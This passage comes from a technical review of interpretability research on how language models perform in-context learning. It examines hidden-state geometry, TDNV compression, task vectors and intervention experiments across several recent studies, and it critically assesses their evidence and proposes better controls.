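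They conclude that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context. The evidence is suggestive, but straightening may also be a poor measure for short answers, where the model can work out the answer at a single token and the path has few turns. For the few-shot tasks, they analysed only correct answers, so they could not compare successful and failed attempts. They report the participation ratio only for the grid, tested only Gemma-2 models, and ran no interventions. Still, a steady geometric change in a few-shot prompt can evidently come from the repeated format, which the model has to learn whatever the task.

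### Curves formed by an inferred mean and spread

Prompts of random numbers give researchers even closer control, because they can specify exactly what the model has to infer. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B comma-separated whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The researchers call this the model's "belief" about the mean and standard deviation.

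They collected hidden states at the commas, where the model has to predict a number. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the states formed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation with a fixed mean produced a second curve, at right angles to the first. Two numbers determine each belief, so the states should form a two-dimensional surface, apart from variation caused by the particular samples. This would make the task a useful test of intrinsic dimension estimators on real hidden states, where the true dimension is otherwise unknown.

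The curves are a finding about the model, and the task itself does not require them. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the log-probability of a number x is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\mu x}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

where the constant doesn't depend on x. With σ fixed, changing the mean μ alters the relative scores of the numbers along a straight line. If the model's outputs were exactly normal and the final normalisation had no effect, the states could also lie on a straight line.

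Sarfati and colleagues tested the curve by intervening on last-layer states. They moved states for a mean of 300 halfway along a straight line to those for a mean of 700. The predicted mean rose towards 500, but the predictions became much more spread out. Moving the states along the curve instead kept the standard deviation close to 100. This is causal evidence that position along the curve controls the predicted mean, although intervening at the last layer gives little information about how earlier layers inferred that mean.

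They also switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, while its predicted spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. A learner that gave every number equal weight would have reached a mean of only 500 after another 1,000 numbers. The model must have given more weight to recent numbers, which a prototype rule like the one in Xiong and colleagues' study does not do.

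Linear classifiers distinguished nine means with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last, so there was no layer at which the mean suddenly became available. Attention could supply a rough estimate in early layers by averaging information from the preceding numbers, and later layers could refine it.

The researchers also report that "intrinsic dimensionality" rises across layers and drops at the last one. They computed it from the similarities between the classifiers' weight vectors, so it measures how many directions the classifiers use to read out the mean. It also depends on how the classifiers are trained, since different weight vectors can separate the same states almost equally well. The rise and fall resembles some of the curves for benchmark questions, but those curves show a different quantity.

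### Stories and existing emotional categories

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) extended the study of changing beliefs to ordinary language. After each sentence of a short story, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. The six ratings trace a path as the plot develops. For example, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole and recovers after a rescue.

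They also recorded the hidden state at the end of each sentence while the model read the story without any question about emotions. Linear regressions on the layer 9 states predicted the model's ratings with a typical error of about 0.9 points. The model therefore encodes much of the information behind its ratings before it is asked for them.

Next, the researchers reduced both the ratings and the hidden states to two dimensions and compared the distances between emotions in the two maps. The correlation was 0.92. The distances also closely matched those from human ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is.

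The researchers chose the number of dimensions for the maps, so this doesn't establish that the hidden states are two-dimensional. Six emotions also give only 15 distances to compare. With six concepts chosen to be unrelated, the correlation was still 0.71 and the prediction error rose only to 1.1 points, so much of the agreement doesn't depend on the concepts being related.

Interventions provide stronger evidence for the emotional structure. Pushing the hidden states towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The size of such side effects had a correlation of 0.65 with distance on the map of ratings.

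The model probably learned how emotions relate during pretraining, so a story mainly moves its hidden states through an existing arrangement. In Park and colleagues' grid, the arrangement came from the prompt. A low-dimensional path can therefore occur when a model recognises familiar categories or when it learns new relations, and researchers can distinguish the two only through the design of the task.

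## Whether compression and expansion mark task inference

Jiang and colleagues propose that a model infers its task in the early layers, which compress the demonstrations into a representation of the task, and that the later layers expand this representation to take in the query and produce an answer. A language model would then resemble an encoder–decoder network, which has separate parts for these two jobs, although a language model's design sets no boundary between them. They later retitled the paper *From Compression to Expression* and described the later layers as "expressing" the task representation.

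### Spread within tasks and distance between them

"Compression" here means a fall in task-distance normalized variance (TDNV), which compares the spread of hidden states within each task to the distance between tasks. For each task t, let $\bar h_t$ be the centre of its last-token states at one layer, and let $\mathrm{var}_t$ be their average squared distance from that centre. Then

$$\mathrm{TDNV} = \sum_{t}\sum_{t' \neq t} \frac{\mathrm{var}_t + \mathrm{var}_{t'}}{2\,\lVert \bar h_t - \bar h_{t'} \rVert^2}$$

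The sum counts each pair of tasks twice, once in each order. TDNV falls if prompts for the same task produce more similar states or if the centres of different tasks move apart. Multiplying every state by the same number doesn't change TDNV, so shrinking the whole cloud of states doesn't lower it.

The experiments used two sets of five tasks, with 100 prompts per task and K = 15. In the letter set, the model copies a letter, capitalises it, or gives the letter one before, one after or two after it in the alphabet. In the list set, it gives the first or last item, either of those in capitals, or the number of items. Most results come from DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which handles symbolic tasks well. Jiang and colleagues also tested Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and Mamba, which has no attention and carries information forward in a running internal state.

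In all of these models, TDNV fell in the early layers and rose in the later ones. In DeepSeek-Coder, this pattern held for the letter tasks, the list tasks and a mixture of both.

Jiang and colleagues measured TDNV at successive training checkpoints of Amber, a 6.7-billion-parameter model. TDNV was flat across layers when the weights were random, and the U-shape deepened as training went on. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a similar development in a small model trained on linear regression problems. The model's hidden states began to separate by task at epoch 20, though the separation was clear only from layer 5 onwards. The model's error fell as the separation grew.

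Larger models also reached a lower minimum TDNV. Among Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, those with lower TDNV in the middle layers were more accurate, both with demonstrations and with an inserted task vector. But larger models do many things better, so this correlation is only weak evidence that the compact states cause the higher accuracy.

### How intrinsic dimension can peak where TDNV is lowest

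A minimum in TDNV is compatible with the peak in intrinsic dimension (ID) that Doimo and colleagues found in the middle layers of most models they tested, because a cloud of states can be tight and high-dimensional at the same time. Suppose the states for each of two tasks vary equally in 20 directions, with a total variance of 20, and the squared distance between the two centres is 100. Each ordered pair contributes (20 + 20)/200, or 0.2, so TDNV is 0.4. If the next layer shrinks each cloud to a tenth of its width around the same centre, each variance drops to 0.2 and TDNV to 0.004. The ID stays at 20 because the shrinking is uniform and every point's nearest neighbours still belong to its own task.

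If the layer also spread the remaining variance evenly over 40 directions, the ID would double and TDNV would still be 0.004.

The letter tasks also kept the query fixed, while the ID studies changed it from prompt to prompt. A middle layer could lower TDNV in the letter tasks by discarding the details of particular examples, while also raising the ID on MMLU by representing many features of each question. Measuring both TDNV and ID on the same states would test this, but 100 prompts per task are far too few for a reliable ID estimate.

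Which layers appear to compress or expand the hidden states can also depend on the measure. In Yang and colleagues' study of separability and alignment, the participation ratio rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. By this measure, the early layers expand the hidden states and the later layers compress them, the reverse of Jiang and colleagues' description. The two studies agree on the effect of extra demonstrations, since the participation ratio and TDNV both fell as K grew.

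### Why TDNV rises again

Jiang and colleagues attribute the rise in the later layers to the model incorporating the query. But in the letter tasks, all prompts for the same task have the same query and the same right answer, so incorporating the query can't by itself make their representations more different from each other.

One possibility is that differences between the demonstrations become more prominent again near the output, for example because letters that appeared in the prompt get higher scores. Another is that the task centres move closer together. If the query is "c", the five answers are "c", "C", "b", "d" and "e", and the model may represent these answers similarly even though the rules differ. If the spread stayed the same, halving the distance between the centres would quadruple TDNV. Plotting the spread and the distance separately for each layer would show which happens.

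The late rise in TDNV counts against the possibility that the tight clusters in the middle layers reflect the shared answer instead of the rule. If they reflected the answer, TDNV should keep falling towards the output, where the answer is most explicit. Instead, TDNV rises along with "early-exit" accuracy, which Jiang and colleagues measure by applying the model's output layer directly to a middle layer's states.

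In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) give more direct evidence that later layers apply the task to the query. They trained small transformers on sequences that each came from one of a few hidden sources. In one experiment, each source was a biased die and each sequence was a series of rolls. In another, each source was a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of each next symbol given the current one. To predict well, the model has to work out which die or table produced the sequence.

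For three sources, one analysis measured how the average hidden state depends on the source, the current token, and the combination of the two. If the model represents the source and the token separately, the combination should explain little. It explained at most 1.3% of the differences between averages with dice, but with Markov chains its share rose from under 0.1% in the first layer to 51% in the last.

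If late layers apply the inferred task, the experiments should differ in this way. Once the die is known, the current roll doesn't help predict the next one, whereas a Markov chain's next symbol depends on both the table and the current symbol. The share of variance due to the combination therefore seems a better sign of this stage than a rise in TDNV, at least in small models.

### What additional demonstrations change

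To explain why TDNV fell at every layer as K increased, Jiang and colleagues split the hidden state of prompt i into three parts:

$$h_i(K) = \mu(\infty) + \big[\mu(K) - \mu(\infty)\big] + \big[h_i(K) - \mu(K)\big]$$

Here μ(K) is the average state over many prompts with K demonstrations of the same task, and μ(∞) is the value it would approach with unlimited demonstrations. The first bracket is the bias, the difference between μ(K) and μ(∞). The second is one prompt's deviation from μ(K), and the mean squared length of this deviation is the variance. At the layer with the lowest TDNV, the bias and the variance both fell roughly in proportion to 1/K.

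They derive the same rates for a simplified model with a single layer of linear attention, in which each demonstration is one vector drawn independently from the same distribution. The layer's output is

$$h(K) = \frac{1}{K+1}\left(a_q + \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i\right)$$

where $a_q$ is the query's contribution and $a_i$ is that of demonstration i. On average, the output is a mixture of the state without demonstrations, with weight 1/(K + 1), and the ideal state, with weight K/(K + 1). One demonstration removes half of the bias, and 15 remove about 94%.

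We can use this formula to work out TDNV for two tasks with the same query. Let v be the variance of one demonstration's contribution, the same for both tasks, and let Δ be the distance between the tasks' average contributions. The variance within a task is then $Kv/(K+1)^2$, and the squared distance between the centres is $K^2\Delta^2/(K+1)^2$. Their ratio is

$$\frac{v}{K\Delta^2}$$

so TDNV falls exactly in proportion to 1/K. A layer that only averages its inputs can therefore reproduce the effect of K on TDNV.

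Averaging is compatible with inference. Suppose one die shows a six half the time and another shows it a sixth of the time, and both are equally likely at first. Each six triples the odds in favour of the first die, so after two sixes its probability is 90%. Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding logarithms, so a network can do this inference by adding one contribution per roll. In Yan and colleagues' models, the hidden state was close to a weighted mixture of one vector per source, and the weights tracked each source's probability. On this view, the spread within a task partly reflects the model's remaining uncertainty and shrinks as evidence builds up.

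When Jiang and colleagues added repeated demonstrations instead of new ones, accuracy and minimum TDNV barely changed. The theorem's formula predicts this, because v/Δ² is still divided by the number of different examples when each is repeated equally often. But the formula gives every demonstration the same expected weight, which doesn't match the language models. Corrupting a late demonstration raised TDNV and lowered accuracy more than corrupting an early one. An error had the largest effect at the arrow of the next demonstration, and the effect faded as more correct examples followed.

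### Does the minimum fall at the right layer?

A change in geometry that marks task inference should occur at the layers where the model infers the task. It should depend on what the demonstrations convey rather than on prompt length, and it should disappear when there is no task to infer. Altering it should also affect the model's answers. The evidence for TDNV is much stronger on some of these criteria than on others.

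The best evidence that compression marks where task inference happens comes from inserted task vectors. Jiang and colleagues repeated Hendel and colleagues' insertion test, which uses a dummy query, at each layer. Accuracy with the inserted vector peaked at about the layer where TDNV was lowest, then declined as early-exit accuracy rose. They suggest using the TDNV minimum to find the best layer for a task vector without testing every layer.

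This independent check is fairly good evidence that the two layers coincide. But each curve has a single turning point somewhere in the middle of the network, so they would probably agree to some extent anyway. A stricter test would compare many models or tasks whose best layers differ and check whether the TDNV minimum moves with them.

Other work also finds task information in the middle layers. Yan and colleagues examined 12 language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 12 word tasks, such as finding antonyms. The share of variation along the tasks' own vectors peaked at mid-depth in every model except Gemma-3-4B. In another experiment, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas and read the hidden state at layer 6 of 32. The weight on the correct persona rose from one third to 0.95, so a usable representation of the source can be present well before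 the middle of the network.

The insertion test has limits. Insertion can fail at an early layer because the last token hasn't yet gathered the information from the demonstrations. It can fail at a late layer because the inserted state already encodes an answer to the dummy query, and too few layers remain to replace that answer. Even where insertion succeeds, the model may have worked out the rule earlier, at other tokens.

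Successfully inserting a task vector also doesn't show that compression causes the inference. If the states for a task were spread ten times as widely, each might still carry the rule when inserted. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) points out that researchers know little about how an inserted vector improves the answer or interacts with later parts of the network. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures that a task vector encodes a single demonstration distilled from the original ones. If so, inserting the vector may be more like giving the model one good example than giving it an abstract rule.

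### Task information at the label tokens

On a rival account, the model stores task information in "local task vectors" at the label tokens of the demonstrations. In "a → b", for instance, the state at "b" might already encode "next letter". The last token would then only collect information computed at earlier tokens, and the fall in TDNV would mark when that information arrives.

Jiang and colleagues' own results are compatible with this. They made saliency maps, which combine the strength of attention between two tokens with its effect on the model's loss. In layers 1 to 14, the important connections ran mainly between inputs and labels within each demonstration. These connections shifted towards the last token in layers 15 and 16, and from layer 17 they ran mostly between the query and the last token.

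The known attention heads are consistent with this account. Previous-token heads gather information at the label tokens, and induction heads then copy that information. Yang and colleagues cite work in which induction heads become active 30–40% of the way through a model's layers, which would be about layers 10 to 13 in a 32-layer model. This is shortly before the shift in the saliency maps, although the two results come from different models.

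The one-layer theorem also requires something like local task vectors. If "next letter" and "capital letter" examples made the same average contribution, Δ would be zero and averaging could not separate the tasks. In the simplified model, each demonstration's vector must therefore contain information about the rule before attention combines it with the others.

Mamba's TDNV curve is also U-shaped, which is hard to explain with the simplest version of the rival account because Mamba has no attention heads that could look back at label tokens. A modified version might still work, since the model could extract the rule at each label and store it in its running state.

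A direct test would compute TDNV at the label tokens as well as at the last token. If tasks become distinct at the labels several layers earlier, the TDNV minimum at the last token comes too late to mark the inference. Jiang and colleagues computed TDNV at the arrow in each demonstration, but the model predicts the label at the arrow, so the state there can't yet contain the pairing of that input with its label.

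The choice of tasks also matters. In a letter task, a single pair such as "c → d" nearly identifies the rule, so the model can do most of the inference within one demonstration. But "4 → A, 9 → B" could mean even and odd or small and large, and only a further pair such as "3 → B" rules out the second reading. Rules like this require the model to combine evidence across demonstrations, and TDNV at the last token would be more informative about when that happens.

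### Informative demonstrations or longer prompts

Repeating demonstrations made the prompt longer without lowering the minimum TDNV, which is good evidence that prompt length alone doesn't lower it. New demonstrations, which also add information about the task, did lower the minimum.

TDNV has no baseline without demonstrations. At K = 0, the letter prompts for all five tasks are identical, so the spread within tasks and the distance between them are both zero and TDNV is undefined. Jiang and colleagues instead varied the quality of the demonstrations by replacing some correct pairs with wrong ones, which kept the length and format the same. TDNV rose at every layer as the number of wrong pairs increased. Accuracy barely changed until 40% of the pairs were wrong, then dropped quickly.

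They explain this threshold by noting that the minimum TDNV stays below 1 up to that point, which they take to mean that the spread within tasks is still smaller than the distance between tasks. But five tasks give 20 ordered pairs, so under their formula a TDNV of 1 means that the variance is on average only a twentieth of the squared distance.

Tasks can be easy to tell apart even when the variance within each task equals the squared distance between their centres. If each task's states vary equally in 20 directions with a total variance of 20, and the squared distance between the centres is also 20, the centres are about 4.5 standard deviations apart. If the states are also normally distributed, a boundary halfway between the centres would classify nearly 99% of them correctly. TDNV adds up the spread in all directions, but only the spread along the line between the centres affects this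 boundary's accuracy.

Plain averaging also predicts that noise will raise TDNV. If 40% of the pairs contribute nothing that distinguishes the tasks, the distance between centres falls to 60% of its original value. TDNV then becomes about 2.8 times as high if the spread stays the same. The noise results therefore show that TDNV depends on correct pairs, but they don't show how the model uses those pairs.

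Some of the separation may come from surface features of the prompts. Only the capitalisation task puts capital letters after the arrows, and in the list set only the length task puts numbers there. A model could form distinct clusters by detecting capitals or digits, without inferring any rule. The four tasks that copy a letter or shift it forwards or backwards all use lowercase letters, so TDNV for those tasks alone would be stronger evidence.

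### Prompts with no rule to infer

The U-shape disappeared when all the pairs were wrong and the labels had no relation to the inputs. Part of this result may follow from the definition of TDNV, although it also looks like what we would expect from a measure of task inference.

Suppose the researchers drew the random labels in the same way for every task. The "next letter" and "previous letter" prompts would then come from the same distribution, so their true centres would be the same at every layer. With 100 prompts per task, the sample centres would still differ slightly by chance. The expected squared distance between them would be 2% of the variance within a task, so each pair of tasks would contribute about 50 to TDNV. The curve would be high and nearly flat across layers regardless of what the model computed.

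The result would be more informative if each task kept its own set of labels, such as capitals for the capitalisation task, because the model could still use the labels to tell some of the tasks apart.

A better control would use prompts that differ clearly between tasks but don't allow the model to infer how to answer. For example, each task could pair letters with labels through its own arbitrary code, and the query could be a letter that no demonstration includes. The model could distinguish the codes, especially if different prompts shared some pairs, but not infer the answer. If TDNV had the same U-shape for these prompts, a low value would show only that the model distinguishes the prompts. Xiong and colleagues' hard labelling directions, which the models failed to learn, could be another test, but the researchers measured geometry only at the final layer.

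### Altering the geometry

Jiang and colleagues come closest to changing the spread directly when they insert the mean of many task vectors instead of an individual one, which in effect moves every point in a cluster to its centre. Accuracy improved and was again highest near the layer with the lowest TDNV. This suggests that variation around the centre interferes with the task. However, averaging over different queries as well as different demonstrations also removes information about the dummy query, which could account for some of the gain.

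In the later layers, Yang and colleagues kept only the 10 directions in which the states varied most and applied the output layer to the result. This raised accuracy by more than 10% at some layers, with the largest gains just after alignment began to improve. The experiment shows that variation in the discarded directions obscured the answer at those layers. It tests how the model reads out an answer, so it provides little evidence about how the model infers the task.

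Yan and colleagues ran the strongest interventions, using small transformers. At each position, they replaced the part of the hidden state that lay along the task vectors with a random mixture of those vectors, then checked whether the model's predictions matched the same mixture of sources. The mismatch between the two distributions fell from 0.11 to 0.03 with dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 with Markov chains. When they swapped or rotated the task vectors within the same plane, the mismatch was 0.14 to 0.20. The state's location relative to each task vector therefore controls the prediction.

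They also tested whether models use the same directions for familiar and new tasks. Three main tasks made up 90% of the training data, and many rarer tasks made up the rest. The researchers then removed either the directions of the three main task vectors or a second set of directions, perpendicular to the first, which they had chosen for its effect on the rarer tasks. The table gives the loss of performance as a percentage of what the model normally gains from its context, averaged over middle layers:

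| Experiment | Directions removed | Main tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Second set | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Second set | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | Task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Linear regression | Second set | 3% | 85% |

Removing random directions lowered performance on new tasks by at most 3%. These models therefore recognise familiar tasks and learn new ones through largely separate parts of the hidden state.

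The separation also helps explain why task inference has no fixed effect on dimension. Recognising a known task can confine hidden states to a few directions, while learning a new one can require more. For example, three task vectors lie in a plane, so a model choosing among three known dice can represent its choice in two dimensions. Describing an arbitrary six-sided die takes five numbers, because the six probabilities must add up to 1. Yan and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that if predictions for new tasks vary in many more directions than the task-vector plane has, a model can't make them accurately while keeping its states close to that plane.

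In the 12 pretrained models, states for familiar word tasks moved towards their task vectors as demonstrations accumulated. When Yan and colleagues applied an unnatural transformation to the words or answers, the states stayed nearly perpendicular to those vectors. The small models showed a similar pattern, but two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular anyway. The researchers describe their evidence from pretrained models as observational and leave causal tests to future work.

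They also found a task for which compact task representations don't form. They hid a balanced string of brackets among random tokens and trained a small transformer to predict the sequence, which it did almost as well as possible. At positions where a bracket had to match one much earlier, the hidden string and its last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the hidden states. The model kept track of the entire sequence of brackets so far, which explained all but about 3% of the variation, while a count of the brackets still open left 58–84% unexplained. A model can evidently use its context well without gathering the states for each task around a single point.

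No experiment on language models has yet changed only the spread of the task clusters. Researchers could take ordinary prompts with demonstrations and, at the layer where TDNV is lowest, move each last-token state towards or away from its task's centre while keeping the centres fixed. If accuracy rose as the clusters tightened and fell as they widened, by more than it changed after random shifts of the same size, compactness would matter to the answer. To test whether it matters to task inference, they would have to make the same change in earlier layers and at the label tokens, before the rule reaches the last token.
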